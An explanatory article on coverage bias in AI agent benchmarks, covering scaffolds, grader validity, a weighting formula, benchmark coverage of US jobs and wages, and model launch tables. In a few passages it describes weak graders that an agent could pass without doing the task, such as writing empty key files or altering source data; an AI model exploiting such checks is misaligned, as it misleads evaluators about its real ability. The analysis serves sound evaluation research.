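# Coverage bias in the evaluation of AI agents

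## What agent benchmarks measure and what coverage bias means

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as running commands, calling other software or clicking through websites, and chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Most benchmark tasks are short and precisely specified, and a program can mark them right or wrong. But much of the work people would like to hand over to agents takes days or weeks, and only someone who knows the field can judge the result. Coverage bias is the error in conclusions about agents in general that arises because researchers test some kinds of task far more than others.

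### From instruction to score

An agent works in a loop. The model receives an instruction and a list of the tools it may use, and writes an action, such as a terminal command. A layer of ordinary software, called the scaffold (or the harness in many papers), executes the action and returns the output to the model as new text. This repeats until the model signals that it is finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or money. The scaffold supplies the model's tools, instructions and memory. It also controls less visible details, such as how much of the earlier output stays in the model's input and what happens after a malformed command.

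A benchmark for agents needs a task, an environment for the agent to act in, a scaffold that connects the model to that environment, and a grader that scores the result. Terminal-Bench's *Tutorial*, written for people who want to contribute to this benchmark of command-line work, uses a deliberately easy example that one correct command can solve. The task is to generate an SSH key pair (two small files that let a person log in to a remote computer) with no password and save it in a stated location. The environment is a container, an isolated miniature computer on which the task's author has already installed the necessary program. Terminal-Bench's own scaffold, Terminus, passes the instruction to the model and runs the commands the model writes.

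The grader then runs two short tests, which the benchmark copies into the container only at this point so that the agent cannot read them while it works. One test checks that both files exist. The other checks that only the owner may read the private key and that anyone may read the public one. If both tests pass, the task counts as solved, and the benchmark's headline score is the share of tasks solved. The task author also writes a reference solution and runs it first to prove that the task is solvable.

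Those two tests don't check what the files contain. An agent that created two empty files with the right permissions would pass, and according to the tutorial, a real task would need further checks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, call this a failure of outcome validity, meaning that a passing mark does not guarantee that the agent did the task. They separate it from task validity, which fails when an agent can succeed without the ability that the task should measure. Their example is the airline portion of τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Some of its requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark gave an agent that did nothing credit for handling them correctly. That agent scored 38%, ahead of one built on GPT-4o. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks they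 examined, seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven had flaws in task validity.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the environment afterwards. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but it has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. Results also vary between attempts. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row, so a single success rate can make an agent look more reliable than it would seem to someone who depends on it daily.

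An agent's benchmark score depends on both the model and the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of tasks on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro under a standardized scaffold and 55.4% under Anthropic's own Claude Code. It is less clear how far this generalizes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three scaffolds on a revised version of that benchmark and found that the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, against 32% for the choice of task. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use, with one model, Kimi K3, using twice as many tokens per solved task under one scaffold as under another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) suggests that both findings can be right, because the effect depends on the benchmark. Its measure of how similarly models rank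 under different scaffolds ranged from 0.15 on a web benchmark to 0.85 on one about reproducing scientific results, though the low figure is very uncertain. Newer benchmarks such as *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) keep task, agent and environment separate in software, so that evaluators can swap agents without changing the tasks.

### Three heavily tested families, and the work outside them

Much agent testing falls into three task families. In single-turn tool use, the model sees one request and a list of functions, and must pick the right function and fill in its arguments. Asked for tomorrow's weather in Oslo, it should call the forecast function with that city and date. The test ends there, so the model doesn't have to act on the result. In short web navigation, the agent completes a small task on a website, usually in a few dozen actions or fewer. WebArena, one of the standard benchmarks,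 checks the site's records to see whether an order went through. In narrow coding, the agent makes a well-specified change to one code repository. SWE-bench Verified uses problem reports from popular Python projects, and a fix passes only if the failing tests now succeed and the other tests still do.

Most of the remaining work is long-horizon, open-ended or both. A task is long-horizon if it consists of many dependent steps that would take a skilled person many hours, days or weeks. A task is open-ended if nobody has fully specified the goal or the standard of success in advance, so judging the result takes expertise. Research reports, for example, are open-ended. Anthropic points out that "comprehensive" means different things in a market scan and in due diligence before an acquisition, and that experts may disagree about a given report.

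The two properties are separate, though people often conflate them because large projects tend to have both. MirrorCode, a benchmark by the research group Epoch AI and the evaluation organization METR, has long tasks with complete answer keys. The agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code, and the copy must give exactly the same output as the original on a set of tests, some of which the agent never sees. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. It estimates that an engineer without AI help would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The original is open-source, so the model may have seen the code in training. However, models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorization and failed to rebuild some that did.

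That is strong evidence about long work with an exact standard of success, but much weaker evidence about long work in general, since few projects come with a finished original to compare against. Short tasks can also lack an exact standard. A two-sentence apology to an angry customer takes five minutes to write, but no test suite can determine whether its tone is right.

Evaluations also differ in whether the agent works in the real world or in a sealed copy of it. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) classifies evaluations along five dimensions and separates duration from openness, meaning contact with live users, services or platforms. In one of its examples, an Anthropic experiment, Claude agents built a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. The project was very long but stayed inside a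 sandbox.

### Relevance, coverage and representativeness

Developers who defend a benchmark as realistic may be claiming relevance, coverage or representativeness. Relevance means that a task resembles some real work. Coverage is the share of a defined range of work that the tests include. Representativeness means that the tasks occur in the same proportions, and with the same difficulty, as in the work itself. For example, an imaginary benchmark for accountants might have ninety-nine exercises in entering invoices and one audit. Every task would be relevant and both activities would be covered, but the score would barely reflect skill at auditing.

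Adding tasks does not necessarily add coverage. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) defines coverage for tool-using agents by the sequence of tool calls that a correct solution requires. By that definition, a hundred differently worded requests are near-duplicates if they all require looking up an order and refunding it. Psychologists who design tests have long called the general concern content validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes it as whether an evaluation covers the full scope of what it should measure or "only an easily measurable subset". The paper cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, sorted by the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant questions, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up, 31.2% concerned reliable performance, and none concerned self-replication or evading human oversight. For agents specifically, *How Well Does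 Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) finds that benchmarking effort is concentrated in mathematical and engineering domains.

Representativeness is harder to achieve because it requires deliberate sampling. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, treating each one's items as a sample from a far larger set of possible items. At least 27% of the benchmarks drew items from whatever data was convenient, and only 17.1% used random sampling for any part. One of the paper's examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. These problems are relevant and cover the topic, but they are not representative in difficulty, so a model's score on AIME would not predict how it copes with larger numbers.

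### Coverage bias as a formula

Suppose that an agent has score *sᵢ* on task family *i*. Let *wᵢ* be that family's share of the tests and *vᵢ* its share of the work that someone wants to know about, with each set of shares adding up to 1. The reported average is Σ *wᵢsᵢ*, and the average that the person actually needs is Σ *vᵢsᵢ*. Coverage bias is the difference:

**Coverage bias = Σ (*wᵢ* − *vᵢ*) *sᵢ***

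In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) proposes replacing a benchmark's own weights with weights that match how people use the system. The following example draws on this paper, but all its numbers are invented.

| Task family | Score | Share of tests | Share of work | Contribution to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn tool use | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.10 | +0.135 |
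| Short web navigation | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.15 | +0.070 |
| Narrow coding | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.15 | +0.200 |
| Long open-ended work | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.100 |
| **Weighted average, or total** | | **0.74** | **0.435** | **+0.305** |

The agent's average score is 0.74 on the tests but 0.435 over the work. Every score in the table is accurate, so the error comes entirely from the weights. It would disappear if each kind of task made up the same share of the tests as of the work, or if the agent did equally well on every kind.

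By the same arithmetic, unbalanced testing can exaggerate or hide progress. If a new model raises the coding score by 0.1 and changes nothing else, the reported average rises by 0.04, but the average over the work rises by only 0.015. If it instead raises only the score on long open-ended work by 0.1, the reported average rises by just 0.01, while the average over the work rises by 0.06.

The right work shares *vᵢ* depend on the question. A company that wants an agent only for fixing well-described bugs should put all the weight on narrow coding. Its target is 0.8, so the reported 0.74 is slightly too low. An economist might weight by hours worked or by wages. Gans suggests usage logs, which suit a company that wants to know how its present users fare. They are a poor guide to what agents could take over, since people tend not to delegate work they expect an agent to do badly. In Gans's model,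 users who have learned to avoid an unreliable area may never find out that a later system has improved there.

Gans also gives a reason to expect averages to overstate how well a system performs for users. In the model, a system knows the answers at scattered points and makes larger errors in the wider gaps between them. If one gap is 2 metres wide and another is 8, a test that counts each gap once reports an average of 5 metres. But someone who walks the whole distance spends 80% of it in the wide gap, so the average gap weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. When the known points fall at random, users meet twice the average error that such a test reports. This assumes that the points' locations are unrelated to where users' work falls. The difference would be smaller if developers trained hardest on the tasks that customers want most.

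The formula has three limits. It needs a score for every family, so someone must separately measure performance on work that no benchmark covers before calculating the bias. It also assumes that each score is accurate, and the weights cannot correct errors caused by faulty graders, unusually easy items or contamination (the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data). Finally, the average counts a correct function call and a finished three-week project as equal units, which is reasonable only if the shares reflect how much work each one represents.

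### Where progress looks most credible

The heavily tested families in the example also have the best evidence of improvement. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, July 2026), a synthesis from the University of Oxford, reviews 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks. Most of it lists failures, such as invented arguments in function calls, plans that meet each constraint separately but not all of them together, and agents that lose track of the goal in long runs. But it also reports substantial progress in single-turn tool use, short web navigation and narrow coding. It describes improvement as most credible where tasks are "best-specified, shortest in horizon, and narrowest in scope".

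Part of that pattern probably comes from how much each kind of task is tested. Albayaydh and colleagues trust the gains in web navigation and coding largely because they appear across several independently built scaffolds, and only task families that many teams test can have that evidence. Families that few teams test could have improved just as much without leaving comparable evidence. But their sources also point to a real difference in performance. Web agents that succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks succeeded on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history of interaction.

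The synthesis is, by its own description, a narrative review without a pre-registered protocol for finding and selecting papers. It excludes papers that reported leaderboard scores without analysing errors, which probably tilted the selection towards older models. Several of its scores were out of date on publication. It puts leading coding agents at 50–60% or somewhat above on SWE-bench Verified in 2026, but Anthropic had reported in January of that year that models had passed 80%. It also repeats a 2025 finding that "current" models succeed on fewer than one in ten tasks that take a person over about four hours, which fits badly with a model that can rebuild a 16,000-line program. Both figures make agents look weaker than they were by mid-2026, and the second also exaggerates the gap between short and long tasks, at least for software with an exact test of success.

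## What is tested, compared with the US labor market

Calculating coverage bias requires knowing how both the tests and the work are divided among kinds of task. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, which Zora Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford published in March 2026, estimates both for the United States. They sorted tasks from 43 agent benchmarks into the categories that the US government uses to describe jobs, then compared the result with how many people do each kind of job and what they earn. Their main finding, that computing makes up a far larger share of the tests than of the labor market, is well supported, but several of the numbers they report for it are not.

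### Matching benchmark tasks to jobs

The categories come from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the work of each occupation in short task statements, such as "prepare adjusting journal entries" for accountants. It contains about 18,800 of these statements. Survey respondents rate each task's importance to the job on a five-point scale (*Who Delegates to AI?*, 2026).

Wang and colleagues arranged this material into two trees. The domain tree divides work by type of job into 23 job families, such as management or legal work, which contain 743 occupations and 5,806 tasks that involve using a computer. The skill tree divides work by activity, whatever the job. It starts with four categories (information input, mental processes, work output and interacting with others) and ends in 41 activities, such as getting information.

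OpenAI's GPT-5 then labeled each benchmark task with every category in either tree that the task involved, using the task's instructions and a list of the categories. For example, a request to check how a company categorized its expenses belongs to both business and financial operations and office and administrative support, so it counts once in each. Most tasks (77.1%) matched more than one job family, and 8.0% matched none.

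This explains why the results give shares of 19,179 "examples" although the model read only 10,288 tasks. The larger number is almost certainly the total of matches between tasks and job families, about two for each task that the model could match to any family.

The 10,288 tasks are a sample of the 72,342 in the 43 benchmarks. To save money, the authors drew tasks from each benchmark five at a time and stopped once new batches added almost nothing to the range of work covered. In practice, they took every task from benchmarks with 300 or fewer, and exactly 300 from nearly all the larger ones. When they replayed their stopping rule with the tasks in 500 random orders, sampling ended after an average of 14 tasks for WebShop, a simulated online store, and 90 for SWE-bench. So the 300 looks like a separate minimum they set. The replays used only tasks already in the sample, so they cannot show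 what the excluded tasks would have added.

This sampling greatly reduces the share of large benchmarks. ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop together hold 68% of all the tasks but only 14% of the sample. Software-engineering benchmarks fall from 34% of the tasks to 25%, mostly because ColBench contributes only 860 of its 20,020 automatically generated tasks. The reduction makes sense for measuring breadth, because thousands of WebShop tasks are variations on buying a product. But the shares in the results depend on the chosen sample size, and a limit of 100 or 1,000 tasks per benchmark would have changed them.

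The paper describes two human checks of GPT-5's matching. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 randomly chosen tasks, with agreement of 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. In an appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%. The paper does not explain how the two checks relate.

Either result is good enough for the large categories. If a tenth of the matches to computing belonged elsewhere, its share would fall from 45% to about 40%. The shares for small categories are less reliable. Legal work has 0.3% of the matches, or roughly 60, while an error rate of 9% across all 19,179 would mean about 1,700 wrong matches. The annotators' sample of 90 tasks may not have included any legal work.

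Many disagreements came from vague instructions. A request to build a music recommendation system could count as media work because of its subject, or as computing because someone has to program it. Such cases were most common in GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, and in ColBench, the benchmark with the most tasks in the sample.

### Broad coverage, heavy concentration

The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* and DeepLearning.AI's *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* both describe the study's charts and report 8,622 matches for computing and mathematical work, which is 45% of the total. Office and administrative support has 3,186, or 17%. Management has 1.4%, architecture and engineering 0.7%, and legal work 0.3%, even though the study classes most of the work in these fields as digital.

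However, only a quarter of the sampled tasks come from the eight benchmarks that the study classes as software engineering, so 45% is not the share of programming tasks. The study's formula seems to count each task at most once per job family. If so, 8,622 matches mean that 84% of all sampled tasks counted as computing, including most of those about websites, office software and science. GPT-5 apparently classified many tasks as computing because they take place on a computer. If a task could instead count once for each matching computing occupation, this repeated counting could also inflate the share.

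The 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the domain tree and 85.4% of the skill tree. These percentages equal 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 activities, so coverage seems to have been measured at that level and not across the thousands of occupational tasks below it. A job family counts as covered if it matches even one benchmark task, so legal work, with about 60 matches, counts as much as computing, with 8,622. The benchmarks can therefore cover more than half of all job families even though nearly half of the matches fall in one family.

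A benchmark's coverage also has little to do with how many tasks it contains. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, covers 11 job families and 24 activities with 220 tasks, while the 300 tasks from SWE-bench cover 3 job families and 7 activities.

Benchmarks concentrate on the activities of getting information and working with computers. The Decoder reports 6,840 matches for working with computers and none for guiding subordinates or developing teams. Wang and colleagues find that benchmarks give minimal coverage to the entire category of interacting with others, though it is part of almost every job.

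They add that the two favored activities account for less than 5% of employment, but their own figures of 3.1% and 2.4% add up to 5.5%. The percentages are also misleading. The authors weighted each occupation's number of workers by how important an activity is to the job, and apparently then divided by the total for all 41 activities. If every activity mattered equally in every job, each would get 2.4%. Even an activity that everyone rated 5 out of 5 would get only 4% if the other forty averaged 3. No activity can have a large share by this measure, so the figures do not mean that few workers need information or computers. The authors warn against reading them as numbers of workers. The near-absence of interaction with others is better evidence of a gap, because it doesn't depend on this calculation.

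A separate count in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) partly confirms this. Hudson sorted 452 public benchmarks, many of which don't involve agents, into the same 41 activities and found none for physical or managerial activities. Hudson classified each benchmark as a whole by what it mainly measures, whereas Wang and colleagues let GPT-5 list every activity a task involved. This probably explains why they found at least one match for 35 activities. Measured coverage depends heavily on how loosely benchmarks or tasks are matched to activities, but under both rules almost nothing tests managing people.

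It is less clear how much of that gap agents could fill. The study describes management as 88% digital, architecture and engineering as 71%, and legal work as 70%, and argues that opportunities for near-term productivity gains are being missed. But these figures come from a language model that had to label each O\*NET task either digital or physical. Talking to an employee about poor work is neither, and the model would probably label it digital. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) used stricter criteria, keeping a task only if the occupation mainly involves computers, a person can finish the task on a computer, and the task comes up more than once a month. That left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations, compared with 5,806 in 743.

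### Jobs and wages as yardsticks

Wang and colleagues put computing at 7.6% of US employment, and their project page, *AI Agents for Human Work*, states that "92.4% of human employment lies elsewhere". But their chart shows 5.2 million workers in the field, which would be 7.6% only if total employment were about 68 million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts roughly 155 million jobs, and its *Data tables for the overview of May 2024 occupational employment and wages* put computing's share at 3.4% for the same year as the chart.

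The study's counts of office workers (18.2 million) and managers (11 million) fit the official shares, so the problem seems to be the total. Perhaps the authors divided by their estimate of digital work alone, which they calculated for other purposes, but they don't say so in the paper. If 7.6% is a mistake, it makes the imbalance look smaller than it is. Computing's 45% of matches is six times 7.6% but thirteen times 3.4%. Software-engineering benchmarks alone supply a quarter of the sampled tasks, and even that is about seven times 3.4%. The Decoder's headline, that benchmarks ignore 92% of the labor market, overstates the imbalance, since more than half of the matches are outside computing.

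Counting jobs shows how many people's work the tests resemble. Total wages give more weight to highly paid work and are closer to what employers might save or gain if agents did the work. The table below uses the study's shares of matches and jobs data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Total wages are the number of jobs times mean annual pay.

| Job family | Share of matches | Share of US jobs, May 2025 | Share of US wages, May 2025 |
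|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematical | 45% | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| Management | 1.4% | 7.2% | 14.9% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Legal | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.7% |

Computing's share of the tasks tested is thirteen times its share of US jobs but only eight times its share of wages. Management's share of the tasks is a fifth of its share of jobs and a tenth of its share of wages. Someone who cares about economic value should therefore worry more about the lack of management tasks, and somewhat less about the excess of computing tasks, than someone who counts jobs.

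The 1.4% figure for management is uncertain, because *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* takes a count of 676 matches from the study's chart, which would be 3.5%. The article also differs from the paper on which model did the matching, so it may be wrong about the count too. Either figure is less than half of management's share of jobs and less than a quarter of its share of wages.

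The study calculates its wage totals from median pay, which understates the total for occupations where a minority earns far more than the rest. Lawyers, for example, earn a median of $76.76 an hour but a mean of $89.35. The Bureau of Labor Statistics data also exclude the self-employed and partners in unincorporated firms, so they include no freelancers and probably too few senior lawyers.

Jobs and wages describe what people do now, which may differ from what they want agents to do. One alternative is usage data. In an Anthropic analysis cited by The Decoder, software development made up nearly half of agents' tool calls. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead focuses on work that people would like to hand over. It starts from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated the duties of their own occupations, keeps occupations with an average desire for automation above 3 out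 of 5, and ranks those by total wages.

The choice affects which tasks a benchmark contains, even within one occupation. Reporters most wanted help checking facts against source material. In the GDPval task that Li and colleagues use for comparison, the agent edits a story from sources that someone has already collected. Both tasks would count the same in a tally by occupation.

### What a count of tasks leaves out

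The number of tasks in a benchmark is also a poor guide to how much attention it gets. WebShop and SWE-bench each contribute 300 tasks to the sample, regardless of how many developers run them. Hudson offers one way to account for attention, which is to weight each benchmark by the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: how widely the top models' scores spread, what fraction of recent models have a score, and how new those models are. For example, a benchmark that separates the top models well (0.9) but has scores for few recent models (0.2) and rates low on their newness (0.3) gets a weight of only 0.054.

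Counting tasks gives the least weight to benchmarks made up of a few large tasks. The Remote Labor Index, a set of complete freelance projects, contributes nine tasks to the study, fewer than any other benchmark. The authors list nine as its total size without explanation. Some benchmark creators keep most of their tasks private to prevent contamination, so outside researchers can map only the public ones, but the authors do not say whether that happened here. The nine projects cover five job families, two more than SWE-bench's 300 tasks. Yet each project counts the same as a single purchase on WebShop, and together the nine make up less than 0.1% of the sample.

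The count excludes single-turn tool use because it covers only benchmarks in which an agent can respond to the results of its actions. It therefore omits one of the three most heavily tested task families and understates how much agent testing consists of short tasks.

The study measures a task's complexity by dividing records of agents' attempts into steps that each serve a goal and counting the steps. Outside computing, business and office work, most tasks had no more than six steps, so in most of the thinly covered fields, the few existing tests are also simple. The scale stops well short of long-horizon work. The most complex example in the paper, at level 14, is implementing a reinforcement learning algorithm. The scale is also rough. Looking for instructions in a project's documentation is at level 8, while writing functions to load and prepare three datasets is at level 4. Even in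 software, where agents had the most practice material, success rates dropped sharply as the number of steps rose.

A match also shows only what a task asks for, and the grader may check less than that. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) inspected the tests for 25 tasks from APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*. In 13 of the tasks, an agent could alter the source data and still pass. One task asks for a script that uploads a list of users. Six tests check, among other things, that the script runs and writes a non-empty file to the right place, but none compares the uploaded rows with the original list. GPT-5 would match such a task to record-keeping based on its instructions, although a passing score doesn't show that the records are correct. Hua and colleagues also warn that a benchmark named after a whole profession can sample only a small part of it.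 Benchmarks therefore probably cover less work than the figure of 56.5% of job families suggests.

### Convenience as an explanation

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to "methodological convenience", meaning that researchers favor fields where they can easily write instructions and verify results. This is plausible, but a count of the tests in each field cannot establish why researchers built them there, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how easy each field is to test.

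The same pattern could appear if researchers mostly tested the kind of work they do themselves, or if developers concentrated on what their customers pay for. Some may also expect better programming agents to speed up work in other fields, a benefit the paper acknowledges. Telling these explanations apart would require rating how easily a program can check results in each field, then comparing fields that are equally easy to check but differ in demand.

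## What developers and combined indexes report

A benchmark shapes how people see agent progress only if someone runs it and publishes the score. Most readers see these scores in the results tables that developers release with a new model, or in indexes that combine many benchmarks into one number. The tables from two large launches in autumn 2026 were broader than the heavy testing of three families would suggest. Neither table included function calling, and professional and scientific work took up about as much space as coding and computer use combined. Both tables included almost no long, open-ended work.

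### Two launch tables

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November, has a table of 14 benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch page from September, has 40 rows of results. Some rows are variants of one test, such as the same retrieval exercise at two text lengths, and merging them leaves 37 benchmarks. The count below covers only these two launches and leaves out Google's Gemini 4, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and OpenAI's later GPT-6.2.

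Each benchmark counts once. A benchmark is an agent test if it requires the model to act through tools or in a simulated environment, or if it isolates one step of that work, such as finding a button in a screenshot. An exam question that allows tools but doesn't require them is not an agent test. Tests of work that is both long and open-ended have their own row, and the other agent tests are grouped by subject. Cybersecurity is listed separately because it overlaps with coding.

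| Kind of test | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0 | 0 |
| Web or computer use | 2: OSWorld 2.1, WANDR | 3: OSWorld 2.0, BrowseComp, ScreenSpot-Pro |
| Coding | 2: FrontierCode 2.0, FrontierSWE v2 | 4: Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE, FrontierCode 1.1, internal database migration |
| Cybersecurity | 2: CyScenarioBench, CVE Rediscovery | 5: ExploitBench, a newer internal ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SRE-Bench, SEC-Bench Pro |
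| Other professional or scientific work | 4: AutomationBench, Terminal-Bench-Science, AA-Briefcase, protein binder design | 9: AutomationBench, Terminal-Bench-Science, Agents' Last Exam, BenchCAD, GeneBench Pro, MedChemBench, LifeSciBench, internal design, internal data science |
| Long, open-ended work | 1: Remote Labor Index | 0 |
| Other agent tests | 1: RoboDojo Sim (robotics) | 5: ARC-AGI-3 and four tests of safe behavior |
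| Not an agent test | 2: Humanity's Last Exam, Chartography | 9: Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath Tier 4, GPQA Diamond, ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, HealthBench Professional, sheet-music transcription, long-text retrieval, hallucination |
| Combined indexes | 0 | 2: Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and Coding Agent Index |
| **Total** | **14** | **37** |

Of the 38 agent tests in the two tables, 11 cover coding or web and computer use, 13 cover other professional or scientific work, and 7 cover cybersecurity. These counts depend on debatable choices. If cybersecurity counts as coding, the first group grows to 18, nearly half of the total. Five of OpenAI's professional tests (BenchCAD, GeneBench Pro, MedChemBench, LifeSciBench and the internal design tasks) may involve only writing one answer rather than acting through tools. Without them, the professional group shrinks to 8.

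Under any of these choices, the launches look different from the research literature that Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed. Function calling is missing, and most of the web and coding tests are not the short ones. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. SWE-bench appears in neither table, although the programmer Willison (2026) described it in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* as a benchmark that labs "love to list". Mind2Web, an older web benchmark, appears on OpenAI's page only in a claim about speed.

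The later GPT-6.2 launch seems to have continued in the same direction. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI's highlights included tests of legal assignments and biological data interpretation, as well as Agents' Last Exam, which covers multistep professional work.

Neither of the two counted tables has a test devoted to management or law, fields where Wang and colleagues also found few benchmark tasks. Adding a professional benchmark does not necessarily make a developer's models easier to compare with those of its rivals. In 13 of OpenAI's 40 rows, the only scores are for OpenAI's own models.

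### Long work appears mostly as anecdotes

The Remote Labor Index, the set of freelance projects mentioned earlier, is the only one of the 38 agent tests that clearly combines long tasks with expert judgment of the result. Agents' Last Exam and AA-Briefcase, which scores knowledge work partly on presentation and analytical quality, might also count under a looser rule.

Developers' claims about longer work usually take the form of examples. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in black hole physics, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, in 30 hours. Google also advertises "long horizon capabilities" in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

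Such examples are strong evidence that an agent can sometimes do the work, but a reader can't calculate a success rate from them without knowing how many comparable projects the developer tried and how much human help each one had. A list of successes can therefore overstate how reliably agents do such work, although a table with few long tasks can understate what they have achieved.

Anthropic's table includes one benchmark of long, open-ended tasks, the Remote Labor Index, and it shows rapid progress. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1. That gain of 23.4 percentage points is larger than the gain on either coding benchmark (16.7 and 13.6 points) and about four times the gain on OSWorld (5.8 points).

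However, OSWorld had less room for improvement, since Fable 5.1 already scored 83.5%. Fable 5.2 removed 35% of the remaining shortfall on OSWorld and 29% on the freelance projects, so progress on OSWorld was slightly greater by this measure. Neither measure supports the idea that progress was confined to short tasks. Fable 5.2 still scores far lower on the freelance projects, so someone who saw only its OSWorld score would overestimate its ability at them but could easily underestimate how fast that ability was improving.

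Developers also choose which results to put first. OpenAI's opening paragraphs report scores of 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. The full table also includes a score of 37.1% on GeneBench Pro and an overall index on which GPT-6 Astra came fourth of six models, even though OpenAI introduced it as the world's most intelligent. In this case, OpenAI was more selective about which results to feature in the opening paragraphs than about which to include in the table.

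### What a combined index adds up

An index saves readers from comparing dozens of scores, but its makers must decide which benchmarks to include and how much each one counts. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, publishes one of the most quoted indexes. Version 5 of its Intelligence Index has nine components. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) names the four on which that model led:

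- HLE-Diamond, a test of reasoning and knowledge
- AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge
- Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of agents on scientific research
- AutomationBench-AA, a test of agents on business workflows

Two of the four are not agent tests, so the index does not measure agents alone. The other five appear to include coding and knowledge work, where Carbon did not lead. The company's later article on the November standings, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), discusses the totals but does not state the weights.

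Changes to the index can affect scores as much as changes to the models. OpenAI's launch page listed GPT-6 Astra at 61.2 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 58.7 on version 4.1.1, a gap of 2.5 points. By the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) listed GPT-6 Astra at 53 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 12 points lower. Both models were already on the market, so a revision of the index probably caused the change. A month later, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on version 5.0, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*. Plotting these scores together would misleadingly suggest that the model had got worse and then improved.

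Anthropic's table contains enough component scores to calculate how weights affect a ranking. The example below compares GPT-6 Astra with Gemini 4 Carbon on two coding benchmarks (FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2) and three professional ones (AutomationBench, Terminal-Bench-Science and AA-Briefcase's rubric score).

| | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Mean coding score | 54.2 | 51.2 |
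| Mean professional score | 53.8 | 60.2 |
| Index with 50% coding, 50% professional | 54.0 | **55.7** |
| Index with 80% coding, 20% professional | **54.1** | 53.0 |

Carbon leads until coding makes up about 68% of the index, and GPT-6 Astra leads above that. The scores are the same in the last two rows. Differences at the top can also be small compared with ordinary variation between tests. For GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, Anthropic lists 68.1% and OpenAI lists 64.6%. This 3.5-point difference is larger than the 3-point coding gap that the second ranking depends on.

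Real indexes differ in the same way on whether a new model improves on its predecessor. When OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, the score on the Intelligence Index rose by 5 points, but the score on Artificial Analysis' separate Coding Agent Index did not change. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than its predecessor on the Intelligence Index and 3 points lower on the Coding Agent Index. Artificial Analysis attributes that loss mainly to a 14-point drop on one component, a test of answering questions about code.

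Epoch AI calculates its Capabilities Index by fitting a statistical model instead of setting benchmark weights by hand. The model gives each AI system one ability level and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, meaning how sharply scores rise with ability. The index consists of the fitted ability levels, put on a convenient scale. This method lets Epoch compare systems that took different tests. It also makes a benchmark's influence depend on the data, since a test that every leading system passes does little to distinguish them.

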